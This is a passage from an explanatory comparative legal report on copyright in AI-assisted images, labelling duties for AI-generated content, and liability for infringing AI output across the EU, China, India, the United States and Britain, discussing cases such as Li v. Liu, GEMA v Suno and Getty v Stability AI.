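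The Office has also limited its 2025 conclusion to "current generally available technology". In a footnote to its filing, it says that Allen's case does not concern newer models, released from early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Nothing in the record showed that Allen's first 623 prompts had any effect on how Midjourney handled the last one. Someone who tells a newer model to move a lamp to the left and leave everything else alone has a better claim to control. The Office has not taken a position on such cases.

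Ankit Sahni, the Indian lawyer who had earlier registered the AI tool RAGHAV as his co-author, brought a second challenge in California on 8 May 2026. He had photographed a sunset over a building and told an AI tool to render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused registration because the tool had generated the visual elements. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) suggests his facts may be stronger than Allen's, since his own photograph is visible in the result. Visible human work is one of the Office's three routes to authorship. His claim to the Van Gogh style is weaker, because copyright does not protect a style.

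### What the Beijing Internet Court counted in *Li v. Liu*

In February 2023 a man named Li used Stable Diffusion, an image generator with many adjustable settings, to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman, and posted it online. A blogger named Liu used a copy with Li's watermark removed to illustrate a poem, and Li sued.

Li could show the court how he had made the picture:

- He chose a base model and add-on models, which influence the style and the subject.
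- He wrote a list of what he wanted, including the woman's hair, eyes and clothes, film grain and the light of "golden hour".
- He wrote a longer list of what he did not want, such as cartoon styles and badly drawn hands.
- He set the image size, the number of processing steps, the weight the software gave to his prompts, and the seed, a number that fixes the random pattern from which the software starts.
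- After the first result he changed the weight of an add-on model, then the seed, then added prompts on pose and expression. The fourth picture was the one he posted.

In its judgment of 27 November 2023, the court found that Li had designed the woman and her presentation through the prompts and set the layout and composition through the parameters. His successive adjustments reflected his aesthetic choices and personal judgement, so the picture was not a mechanical product. The court treated Stable Diffusion as a tool. Its developers had neither intended to make this portrait nor taken part in making it, so they could not be the portrait's authors. The court held that Li was the author and ordered Liu to apologise and pay him 500 yuan.

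The "more than 150 prompts" often cited in accounts of the case are the separate words and phrases in Li's lists, many of them naming things to leave out. He did not run the software 150 times. Allen made far more attempts than Li and got no copyright in the image that Midjourney produced.

One weakness in the court's reasoning is that a user who changes the seed cannot foresee which picture will result. It is hard to see that change as a creative decision unless choosing among the results also counts, and the American Office rejected such "authorship by adoption". The court counted the choice, along with the prompts and the settings, but did not say whether any one of them would have been enough alone.

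### Later Chinese rulings and guidelines

Chinese courts have still rejected some claims to copyright in AI-generated images since *Li v. Liu*. DLA Piper's *Can AI-generated content be protected by copyright?* (2026) describes a case in which the plaintiff could not regenerate the images from the same prompts. The judges took this as a sign that the images owed more to randomness than to any author. The case appears to be the one about jelly-coloured butterfly chairs, which went on appeal from Zhangjiagang to the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court. Another claim, over a cat-shaped crystal pendant, failed in Beijing in September 2025 for lack of evidence about the creative process. By contrast, a court in Changshu protected a picture of half a heart whose maker had also edited it in other software.

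The person who writes the prompt does not always own the copyright. In 2019 a Shenzhen court gave the copyright in an AI-assisted article to the company that had developed the writing software, because the company had made the relevant choices.

Chinese judges get guidance on such cases. In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court published a set of typical AI cases for other courts to consult, and DLA Piper reports that *Li v. Liu* has that status. The guidelines in Cullen International's benchmark point judges to the kinds of human input that the Beijing judges weighed, but do not specify how much is enough.

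In October 2025 the Supreme People's Court moved AI copyright cases from the specialised Internet Courts to local courts. DLA Piper sees this as a sign that the highest court considers the law fairly settled. That may be right, but many more judges will now decide these cases, and most of them have never handled one. Uneven rulings are at least as likely as consistent ones over the next few years.

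### European courts have left the door ajar

The EU requires an author to make free and creative choices, and others must be able to identify the author's expression with enough precision and objectivity. The Court of Justice held in *Football Dataco* (2012) that labour and skill cannot justify copyright unless they also express originality, and hard work alone is not enough in the United States either. A person who prompts an image generator therefore has to point to something in the picture and show that they chose it.

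National courts have begun to apply this, and they have not ruled out protection. In October 2023 the Municipal Court in Prague accepted that an image made by prompting could in theory have copyright if it were the unique result of a person's creative activity, but the claimant lost because he could not prove such a contribution. On 13 February 2026 the Munich Local Court also considered protection conceivable, in a dispute over AI-generated logos. It would not extend protection where the user gives general, open-ended instructions, however many, and leaves the creative decisions to the machine. Unlike the US Copyright Office, it did not say that a prompt can never be specific enough.

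Italy's 2025 AI law confirms that works made with the help of AI can have copyright if they result from the author's own intellectual work. In January 2023, Italy's Supreme Court had already suggested that using software merely as a tool need not prevent a work from expressing its author's personality. The law removes doubt about whether AI users can qualify as authors, but it does not specify how much they must contribute. The European Parliament's research service reported in December 2025 that there was still no clear threshold anywhere in the EU. The Parliament has asked for clearer criteria.

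Writers who group countries by their authorship rules disagree about where the EU belongs. Bui puts it with the United States in a traditional camp that requires a person to show effective control over the output, and puts China and the United Kingdom in an expansive one. DLA Piper groups the EU with China and the United Kingdom as places where protection is at least theoretically possible, and treats the United States as the strict exception. The European rulings on prompts come from lower courts, and no claimant in Prague or Munich won, so the evidence for both classifications is thin and the EU's position is best treated as undecided.

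### Britain and India have statutes but no rulings

A British claimant has two routes to copyright in an AI-generated image. If the prompts express enough of the person's own creative choices, the image is an ordinary work and the person is its author. If they do not, section 9(3) may still protect the image as a computer-generated work. A prompter could fail to get protection by either route, because it is unclear how originality applies under section 9(3), and no court has decided the point for generative AI.

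It is also uncertain whether the user is the person who makes the necessary arrangements under section 9(3). In *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), the High Court held that the designer of a computer game, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images that appeared during play. DLA Piper thinks an AI developer could rely on this ruling. The comparison seems weak to the extent that the player only triggered images the designer had already drawn, whereas someone who prompts an AI for a lighthouse in a storm supplies the subject. The government also expects the user to be the author in most cases. Many providers' terms of use assign any rights to the user anyway, so the dispute would often matter little in practice.

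In India, writing the prompts for a picture would seem to create the connection between person and work that the Registrar looked for in Thaler's case, and arguably a closer one than starting up a machine does. But the Registrar's order does not deal with people who, unlike Thaler, use someone else's product.

The RAGHAV registration is of little help here. It covered *Suryast*, the sunset picture over which Sahni is now suing in California. If Mishra is right that the Indian office removed only the tool's co-author status, Sahni is the registered author in India of a picture that the American Office has refused to register. But registration in India shows only that an official accepted the form, and no Indian court has examined how much Sahni contributed.

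### Twenty prompts and one picture

Suppose a designer wants a picture of a lighthouse in a storm. She types twenty prompts, each a revision of the last, and keeps the image she likes best. She publishes it unedited, and a rival copies it.

In the United States, the Copyright Office would almost certainly refuse to register the image, since it found Allen's 624 prompts insufficient. She cannot claim authorship through arrangement because she has only one image and arranged nothing within it. We won't know whether a court would agree with the Office until a judge rules on the question, in Allen's case or another.

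She would probably win in a Chinese court if she kept the prompts, settings and intermediate images and can show how her revisions changed the picture, because her position would then be close to Li's. If she kept only the finished picture, she would probably lose, as the owner of the cat pendant image did. These are informed guesses, because the local courts that now hear such cases may differ.

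In the EU, a user's claim to copyright in an AI-generated picture of a lighthouse would depend on her prompts. Under the Munich approach, prompts such as "more dramatic" and "bluer" would not be enough. She would have an arguable case if her prompts fixed the viewpoint, the position of the lighthouse, the direction of the light and the shape of the waves, and those features appeared in the picture. In Britain, she probably has copyright on paper, unless the originality test defeats both routes to it. In India, the Registrar's reasoning would favour her, but it is under appeal and nobody has applied it to an ordinary user.

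| Jurisdiction | Copyright in the unedited picture? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Known for the Copyright Office; no court ruling yet |
| China | Probably, if she can document her choices | Guess from decided cases that point both ways |
| European Union | Probably not, unless the prompts were specific | Guess from lower-court rulings |
| United Kingdom | Probably | Guess from the statute and the government's view |
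| India | Probably | Guess from one order now under appeal |

The answers would be closer if she had drawn the lighthouse herself and fed the drawing into the AI, or repainted the sky afterwards. She would then have some protection in the United States and a stronger claim in the EU and China. But the American copyright would cover only her drawing or her sky. A rival who copied the rest of the picture would not infringe in the United States but might well infringe in China.

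### Do the United States and China really disagree?

Both countries require a human author, look for that person's choices in the work and decide case by case. In both, people who cannot show what they did tend to lose. They may therefore seem to share a principle and differ only in evidence and procedure.

Procedure explains part of the gap. The US Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year, usually before there is any dispute, so its examiners need a rule they can apply quickly. In China, copyright owners can generally sue without registering first, and a judge hearing a single case has time to examine the settings the plaintiff used. Li's case was also sympathetic because the defendant had published his picture without his watermark.

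But differences in evidence do not explain the whole disagreement. If Li had sent the U.S. Copyright Office his complete file, with every prompt, every setting and all four versions, it would almost certainly have refused him registration, because it holds that even highly detailed prompts do not control the result. Withholding his prompts hurt Allen, but the Office maintains that disclosing them would have made no difference. The two authorities disagree about who is responsible for the details that nobody specified. The Office attributes them to the machine, so they belong to no one, while the Beijing court attributed them to the user who had steered the process and accepted the result. They therefore disagree about what authorship is, though this affects a fairly narrow group of works.

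The gap between American and Chinese practice could narrow without either country changing its law. The U.S. Copyright Office refuses protection because the tools are unpredictable, and at least one Chinese court has done so for the same reason. As image editors follow instructions more exactly, this reasoning would lead the Office to accept more of what users do with them, especially step-by-step edits. Chinese courts may keep demanding better records. The change would probably come through individual registrations and judgments, so anyone who looked only at statutes could easily miss it.

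The five jurisdictions already agree on whether a person can be the author of an AI-assisted work at all, so there is no room for further convergence on that question. Only the United States and China have a rule in force on whether prompts alone can be enough to make a person the author, and their rules conflict. The American rule is under challenge, and the Chinese rule depends on the facts of each case. The agreement index is therefore 0, but it is based on a single pair because the other three jurisdictions are undecided.

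## Must AI-generated content be labelled?

The designer with the lighthouse picture may have to label it whether or not she owns the copyright. If the picture looks like a photograph of a real storm and she publishes it for her business, EU law probably requires her to tell viewers that AI made it. China and India also have national labelling duties. The United Kingdom has none, and in the United States the duties come from individual states.

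### Visible notices and hidden marks

A visible notice is a label that people can see or hear without any tool, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. A machine-readable mark is a signal that software detects. One main kind is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the content, such as the name of the AI system and the time of creation. Metadata can hold a lot of detail, but a screenshot doesn't keep it and some platforms strip it when they compress an upload. The other main kind is a watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, sound or choice of words. Watermarks usually survive compression better, but they carry little information and only the right detector can find them.

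Lawmakers can place the duty to label on the company that provides the AI system, on whoever publishes the output, or on the platform that carries it. The provider is best placed to embed a hidden mark because its system generates the content. The publisher knows who will see the content and in what setting. A platform can label uploads whose makers did not disclose that they used AI, but it often has to guess which ones those are.

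### The EU divides the work between provider and user

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and to make the output detectable as artificial (European Commission, *Article 50*). Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing, such as spellcheckers, are exempt.

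The Act makes "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use AI professionally, responsible for visible notices. They must disclose deep fakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility, so most newspapers that use AI for drafting will not need to label their text.

The Act defines deep fakes more broadly than everyday usage does. Its definition covers images, sound and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic portrait of an invented woman can therefore be a deep fake, while an image of a sphinx flying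 over the Eiffel Tower is not. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional still need a disclosure, but it may be discreet enough not to spoil them. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Court of Justice may read the definition more narrowly.

The Act leaves out two groups that Chinese and Indian rules include. Private individuals who make deep fakes for purely personal purposes have no duty to label them, even when they post them on social media. Platforms that only carry other people's content have no duty under Article 50 either, although the European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve existing marks. A private individual's deep fake can therefore circulate without a visible label, and viewers would have to look for the hidden mark that the tool's provider should have embedded.

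Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley. The text adopted by the Council of the EU lets providers whose systems were already on the market wait until 2 December 2026 to begin machine-readable marking. The deadline for visible notices did not move. Deep fakes made before 2 August need no label, but public-interest text published after that date does, even if AI wrote it earlier.

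Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, noted that the grace period had ended and that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The marking duty has applied to older systems for only a few days, so there is no record of enforcement against them yet.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts, shows providers one way to comply. Its first section covers marking by providers, and its second covers visible labels, with an optional EU icon. The Commission and the board of member states judged the code adequate in July 2026 (Reed Smith, 2026). Companies that do not sign must prove compliance in other ways and can expect more questions from regulators.

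Providers who sign the code generally commit to marking content in more than one way because, as Slaughter and May explain, no single technique is currently sufficient. They must use an imperceptible watermark and digitally signed metadata, which lets software check whether anyone has altered the metadata. They may also keep a registry of what their systems have produced.

### China puts a duty on every link in the chain

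China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other authorities. A compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect the same day and sets the form of the labels.

The measures distinguish explicit labels, which people can perceive, from implicit labels in the file's metadata. Providers whose services could confuse the public must add explicit labels to text, sound, images, video and virtual scenes. A video must show the label on its opening frame. The standard requires wording that combines "AI", or the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", with the Chinese for "generated" or "synthesised". The characters must be at least 5% as tall as the shorter side of the picture and stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio file may use a spoken label or a rhythm of short and long tones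 that spells "AI" in Morse code. The metadata must state that the content is synthetic, identify the provider and include a reference number.

Platforms then have to check what users upload and sort it by the strength of the evidence:

- If the metadata identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
- If the metadata is silent but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated.
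- If neither applies but the platform detects traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected.

Uploaders must declare AI content, and the measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label. However, a provider may supply a copy without the explicit label if the customer asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The measures set no fines and leave punishment to existing laws.

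The Chinese system covers private users and platforms, where the EU rules leave a gap, but it requires more checking. A platform that fears punishment for missing labels has a reason to mark doubtful uploads as suspected AI content, and some genuine photographs will probably receive that label. European regulators avoid this problem by requiring less of platforms.

### India's amended IT Rules

India amended its Information Technology Rules in February 2026, effective from the 20th. The rules govern intermediaries, meaning services that host or transmit what users post. They now define "synthetically generated information" as sound, images or video that seem real and depict a person or event in a way people are likely to take as genuine. The definition excludes text on its own. Routine editing is exempt, as are documents and teaching materials made in good faith.

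A service that lets people create such content must label it prominently or, for audio, begin the file with a spoken disclosure. It must also embed permanent metadata or another mark of origin with a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible, and must not let users remove the label. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical means to check the answers, and label the content if the answer is yes.

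India's draft rules, published in October 2025, would have required labels to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the final rules require only that they be prominent. This moved India away from a fixed measurement like China's and closer to the European approach, which leaves the design open. Under a penalty particular to India's system, an intermediary that ignores the rules can lose its legal immunity for content its users post, which may cost a large platform far more than a fine.

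### American states act while Washington argues about stopping them

No general federal law in the United States requires labels on AI-generated content. The Federal Trade Commission can act against an advertisement that misleads buyers, but not merely because it lacks an AI label.

California has the broadest state law. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, sound and video that records the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool and give users the option of adding a visible notice. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

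California's legislature amended the Act in 2025, delaying its start from January to 2 August 2026, the date on which Article 50 of the EU's Act took effect. The amendment also requires large platforms, from January 2027, to detect data about a file's origin and show it to users. Duties for makers of cameras and phones begin in 2028. So far, the law makes AI content traceable but does not require anyone to tell viewers that it is AI-generated.

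Since June 2026, a narrower law in New York has required anyone who produces an advertisement to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" in it, meaning an AI-made human figure whom viewers would not recognise as a particular real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers for a legislative proposal. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding the states by early December 2026. A law that overrode state labelling rules without setting a federal one would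 leave the country with no labelling rule.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, sets another limit. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election videos, partly because the label it required on a parody would have filled the screen. Judges generally give lawmakers more room to require factual notices in advertising, so New York's law is easier to defend than a requirement to label everything people post. This suggests that any national American rule would focus on hidden marks and commercial content.

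### Britain is still waiting for its taskforce

No British statute specifically requires a label on AI content. The UK Government reported broad support for labelling in principle in its copyright consultation, though many respondents wanted a lighter approach to AI-assisted work. The Government promised to explore best practice with industry but did not commit to legislating.

In a statement published by the UK Parliament, ministers announced a taskforce to propose best practice for labelling, with an interim report due in autumn 2026. UK Music, the music industry's trade body, reports that the taskforce has been set up and regrets that it seems to be aiming for best practice instead of legal requirements. In her October letter, Dame Caroline Dinenage asked whether the government still expected to publish the interim report in the autumn. The report does not appear to have been published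 by early December.

Supporters of a legal duty have made little headway. Only 31 members signed a Commons motion that described mandatory labels as proportionate and technically feasible (UK Parliament, *AI content labelling*, 2026). Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, found that labels were young people's most consistent request at seven government events on online safety. The government's response did not mention labelling. A voluntary code seems much likelier than a statute in the next year or two, and it would leave Britain without a legal duty to compare with those in other countries.

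### The five side by side

| Jurisdiction | Who must act | On what content | With which mark | Main exceptions | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Provider; professional user | Provider: sound, images, video, text. User: deep fakes and public-interest text | Provider: hidden mark. User: visible notice | Standard editing; private users; text under editorial control | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 August 2026; marking by older systems from 2 December |
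| China | Provider, platform and uploader | Text, sound, images, video, virtual scenes | Visible notice and metadata | Copies without a visible label on request | Set by existing laws | 1 September 2025 |
| India | Provider, large platform and uploader | Realistic sound, images and video | Visible or spoken notice, and a mark of origin | Routine editing; good-faith documents | Loss of immunity for users' content | 20 February 2026 |
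| United States (California; no general federal rule) | Provider with over a million monthly users; large platforms from 2027 | Images, sound and video | Hidden mark; visible notice optional | Smaller providers; text | $5,000 per violation per day | 2 August 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | None | None | None | None | No law |

The EU, China and India legally require a visible notice on realistic AI video, while the United States and Britain do not. The United States counts as having no national rule because California's law does not bind the whole country. Four of the ten possible pairs therefore agree, which gives an agreement index of 0.4. The split is the same for hidden marks.

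The score for hidden marks depends on whether California's law counts as the American rule. The law's threshold of a million users covers the largest American generators, and their companies are unlikely to run a separate unmarked version for the other states. If the law counted, four jurisdictions would already agree and the index would be 0.6. The score counts only national rules, so either a federal marking law or a British one would be enough to produce convergence.

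Agreement is lower on who must provide the visible notice. The EU gives the task to the professional user, while China and India give it mainly to the provider and the platform. The other two have no national rule. Only 2 of the 10 pairs of jurisdictions match, so the index is 0.2.

### One advertisement in five markets

A shoe company uses a commercial video generator to make a thirty-second film for social media. In the film, a runner who does not exist crosses a mountain pass in the company's new shoe and tells viewers how light it feels. Platforms show the film in all five jurisdictions.

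In the EU, the generator's provider must embed a hidden mark, and the shoe company must add a visible notice because the invented runner is a deep fake. The company cannot rely on the hidden mark, since the European Commission requires a notice people can perceive without a tool. It can hardly claim the lighter treatment for creative works, because the guidelines list a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product among the examples that do not qualify. If the company had filmed a real runner and used AI only for the mountains, it would need no notice as long as the film did not mislead viewers about the shoe.

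The notice must appear when a viewer first sees the film. Social media users often join a video midway, so a caption that vanishes after the opening seconds may not be enough. Reed Smith warns that the duty can apply to anyone who posts a deep fake on the open internet, even if they aren't targeting Europeans. An American company that wants to avoid the duty may have to block European viewers.

In China, neither an English caption nor the EU's icon alone would meet the standard, which prescribes Chinese wording. If the generator's provider does not operate in China, the film's file will probably lack the required metadata, so the company has to declare the use of AI when it uploads it. The Chinese platform then adds its own label.

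In India, the generator should already have labelled the film, and a large platform will ask the company whether the content is synthetic. In the United States, California puts the duty on the generator's provider, while New York requires the company to disclose that the runner is AI-generated. Britain requires no AI notice, but its rules against misleading advertisements still apply, so the shoe must perform as the film suggests. Platforms there may ask for more than the law does, since RPC's *Online Advertising Taskforce* (2026) expects them to adopt clearer governance for AI-generated advertising.

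No ready-made mark would satisfy all of these rules. A hidden watermark alone is not enough in the EU, China, India and New York, and a visible caption alone does not comply wherever the generator must also embed a mark. The company could prepare a single file for all markets, but it would need a caption in Chinese and English, large enough for the Chinese standard and on screen throughout, with the EU icon beside it and both Western and Chinese metadata in the file. The uploader would still have to make the declarations that Chinese and Indian platforms ask for, because no mark in the file replaces them.

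Few companies are likely to use the same visible notice in every country. Advertisers already produce separate versions for language, prices and local rules, so changing the caption costs them almost nothing. With a single notice, they would have to persuade British audiences to ignore a large bilingual notice that British law does not require. Visible notices will probably continue to differ between countries, even where the hidden marks are identical.

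### What shared standards can make uniform

Hidden marks are more likely to converge because a few companies embed them for everyone. The leading standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Software that follows the standard attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited. The EU's code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, concludes that no other technology meets the code's description of signed metadata. IPTC is well informed but not quite disinterested, since it develops metadata standards itself. California's platform duty also refers to widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, and C2PA is the obvious candidate.

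Watermarks are moving the same way. Google has been sharing its watermarking system, SynthID, with other developers, including Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Fact-checkers must now try one company's detector after another. Companies that signed the EU's code have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, with either a common standard for routing queries or a public signpost in the file that shows which detector to use.

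The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These companies serve users in Britain and the United States as well as the EU, and marking everything is simpler than finding out where each user will publish. A British user of their products may therefore receive marked files even though British law does not require it. Midjourney, xAI, ByteDance and Alibaba, which all make widely used image or video generators, were not on the list when the provider section had 95 signatories. They may comply by other means, but they have not publicly committed to the same methods.

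China is the main exception to this common practice. Its standard prescribes its own metadata fields, with codes for the provider and for the platform that distributes the file. A generator sold in both markets could in principle write both these fields and a C2PA record to the same file. But European detectors are not required to read the Chinese fields, and Chinese platforms are not required to read C2PA records, so the two records could inform different people.

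Privacy rules could also make the labelling rules diverge. The European Commission wants marks to record how content was made, not who made it. China's metadata identifies the service, but providers there must keep records of customers who ask for unlabelled copies. The difference is mostly in the records kept outside the file, so it need not prevent a common format. But a provider could not simply apply its Chinese record-keeping to European users.

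Text is harder to label because it loses its metadata when copied into an email, and rewriting it can destroy a watermark. The EU and China require marks on AI-generated text, while California and India do not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its model Claude, and that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

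Marks reach the public only if platforms preserve and display them. Uploading a file can strip out the record that a provider embedded in it, and only China and India now have nationwide rules requiring platforms to show labels to users. Companies also worry about too many notices. Meta signed the EU's code but warned, as PPC Land reported, that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people". That risk is greatest for visible notices, which the technical standards leave to each country's law.

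## Who is liable when AI output copies a work or a person?

If an AI-generated song copies a songwriter's tune or imitates a living singer's voice, the claim could be against the provider whose system generated it, the user who asked for it, or the platform that carries it. Labelling the song as AI-generated does not settle which of them must pay. Liability is direct when a party does the copying itself and secondary when it helps or allows someone else to copy. This distinction is harder to apply to AI because the user gives the instruction but the provider's system does the copying.

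### *Like Company v Google*

The first generative AI case at the EU's Court of Justice concerns a chatbot's summary of a news article. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher funded by advertising, runs a free news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium there. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and critics who feared for the animals, neither of which was in the article.

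Like Company relies on the press publishers' right and does not claim copyright in its articles. The EU created this related right in 2019 to let publishers control how internet services use their publications online. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the court, advised the judges not to answer the training questions because they were hypothetical (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the right covers. His provisional view was that training is generally lawful under the EU's exception for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material),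 which publishers can opt out of.

The questions about the chatbot's answers were relevant because Gemini fetches web pages when a user asks about the news and uses them to write its reply. Szpunar said this can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Chatbots may freely repeat the facts, because the right protects a publisher's investment in producing an article and does not give anyone a monopoly on the news.

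According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the provider is liable if such copying is inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures against it. Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open have consented to this use. Szpunar disagreed, partly because Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a site that blocks them may disappear from search results.

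Like Company would probably lose on this test. Its site had no paywall, and a summary that invented most of its details can hardly have replaced the article. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who are still deliberating and could take a broader view of the risks than he did. Hong reported for Courthouse News that one of them, Octavia Spineanu-Matei, pressed Google at the hearing on whether language models can reproduce memorised text, and that Google's lawyer conceded nobody can rule this out completely. Several academics had warned against a sweeping judgment. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) thought the complaint was plausible but the Hungarian court's questions were a poor basis for general rules, in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*.

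Szpunar considered his test fair to publishers because chatbots need news articles, and publishers who can withhold their articles can sell them. Thibault Schrepel, a competition-law scholar, disputes this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026). He counted 34 points in Szpunar's opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. Szpunar cited no competition authority, although five have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. Schrepel's main argument is that if negotiations fail, a publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing the search traffic that brings most of its readers, whereas Google can base its answers on another publisher's articles.

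This argument is persuasive for a small site like Like Company's, but less so for publishers that negotiate together or for a newspaper whose reporting has no substitute. It also does not change the legal test, because whether an answer copies an article does not depend on who would win a negotiation. But if Schrepel is right, the test would bring small publishers little money, because a chatbot could summarise their free articles in new words, leaving them with no legal claim and little leverage.

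### GEMA's two victories in Munich

A German court has gone further than Szpunar. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that the model had memorised the lyrics and that storing them was itself copying, even though they existed only as numerical probabilities. The court found that showing the lyrics to users was a further infringement and held OpenAI directly liable for it, rather than the users who had typed the prompts, as Bar and Bench's *Law and ChatGPT* records. OpenAI's appeal is before Munich's higher court.

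The same court again ruled largely for GEMA on 31 July 2026, this time against the American music generator Suno. GEMA's staff had entered each song's title, its original lyrics and a musical style, without specifying the melody, harmony or rhythm. They needed 176 identical prompts to get a recognisable version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 for each of the other four songs, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

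Suno blamed GEMA's persistent prompting for the resemblance. The judges rejected this because the prompts were simple and open-ended, and concluded that the tune must have come from the model. They also refused Suno the protection that EU law gives to hosts of other people's content, since the songs were Suno's own output. They found no infringement of the right to make a work available at a time of the listener's choosing, because a user who needs 176 attempts to get a song cannot choose when to hear it. But they found that Suno had infringed a broader right of communication to the public.

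The Munich judges concluded that users who do not determine the details of the output are not the ones copying. The US Copyright Office had reasoned similarly about authorship in Jason Allen's case.

Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar who writes the blog TechnoLlama, accepts when discussing *GEMA v Suno* that output which substantially reproduces a work infringes copyright. But he objects to relying on adversarial prompts, which are written to extract a protected work, because hardly anyone uses Suno to hear an existing song like "Rasputin". He would prefer courts to look at what the public makes, such as AI covers of popular songs. The judges partly answered this objection by noting that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month in 2024, so even one similar song in every 176 attempts would produce a large number of them. But that calculation assumes that ordinary visitors paste in the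 full lyrics of existing songs, and most probably don't.

The Munich court applied a similar rule to statements about people. In May 2026 it held Google directly liable for defamatory text in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. None of these rulings binds courts in other EU countries, and the two GEMA judgments are not final.

### *Getty v Stability AI*

A week before the first GEMA ruling, the High Court in London took the opposite view of what a model contains. Getty Images, a photograph agency, had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. During the trial Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim about output after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced the disputed pictures. Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing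 copy" that Stability had imported into Britain. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model did not store Getty's photographs.

The Munich judges, by contrast, compared memorisation to the compression of an MP3 or JPEG file, which loses some detail but still contains the work. The two courts heard evidence about different models, and only the Munich court had proof that simple prompts made the model reproduce the works, so both findings of fact could be right. But the findings have different consequences for a provider, because a model that contains copies can infringe before anyone types a prompt.

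Getty won a small part of its case under trade mark law. Some images from early versions of Stable Diffusion carried imitations of Getty's watermarks, and the judge held Stability responsible for them, a liability it could not shift to users (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Getty took its copyright argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Getty abandoned its claim about output, so even if it wins, the appeal would not settle who is liable in Britain when a generated picture copies a photograph.

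### The *Ultraman* cases

Chinese courts have given providers the clearest guidance on precautions, in two cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In the first, a website sold access to another company's image generator, which produced images of Ultraman when users asked for them. The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled in February 2024 that the website's operator had itself infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character. The court also found that the operator had neglected its duty of care, because it had no channel for complaints, did not warn users against infringement and did not label the images as AI-generated.

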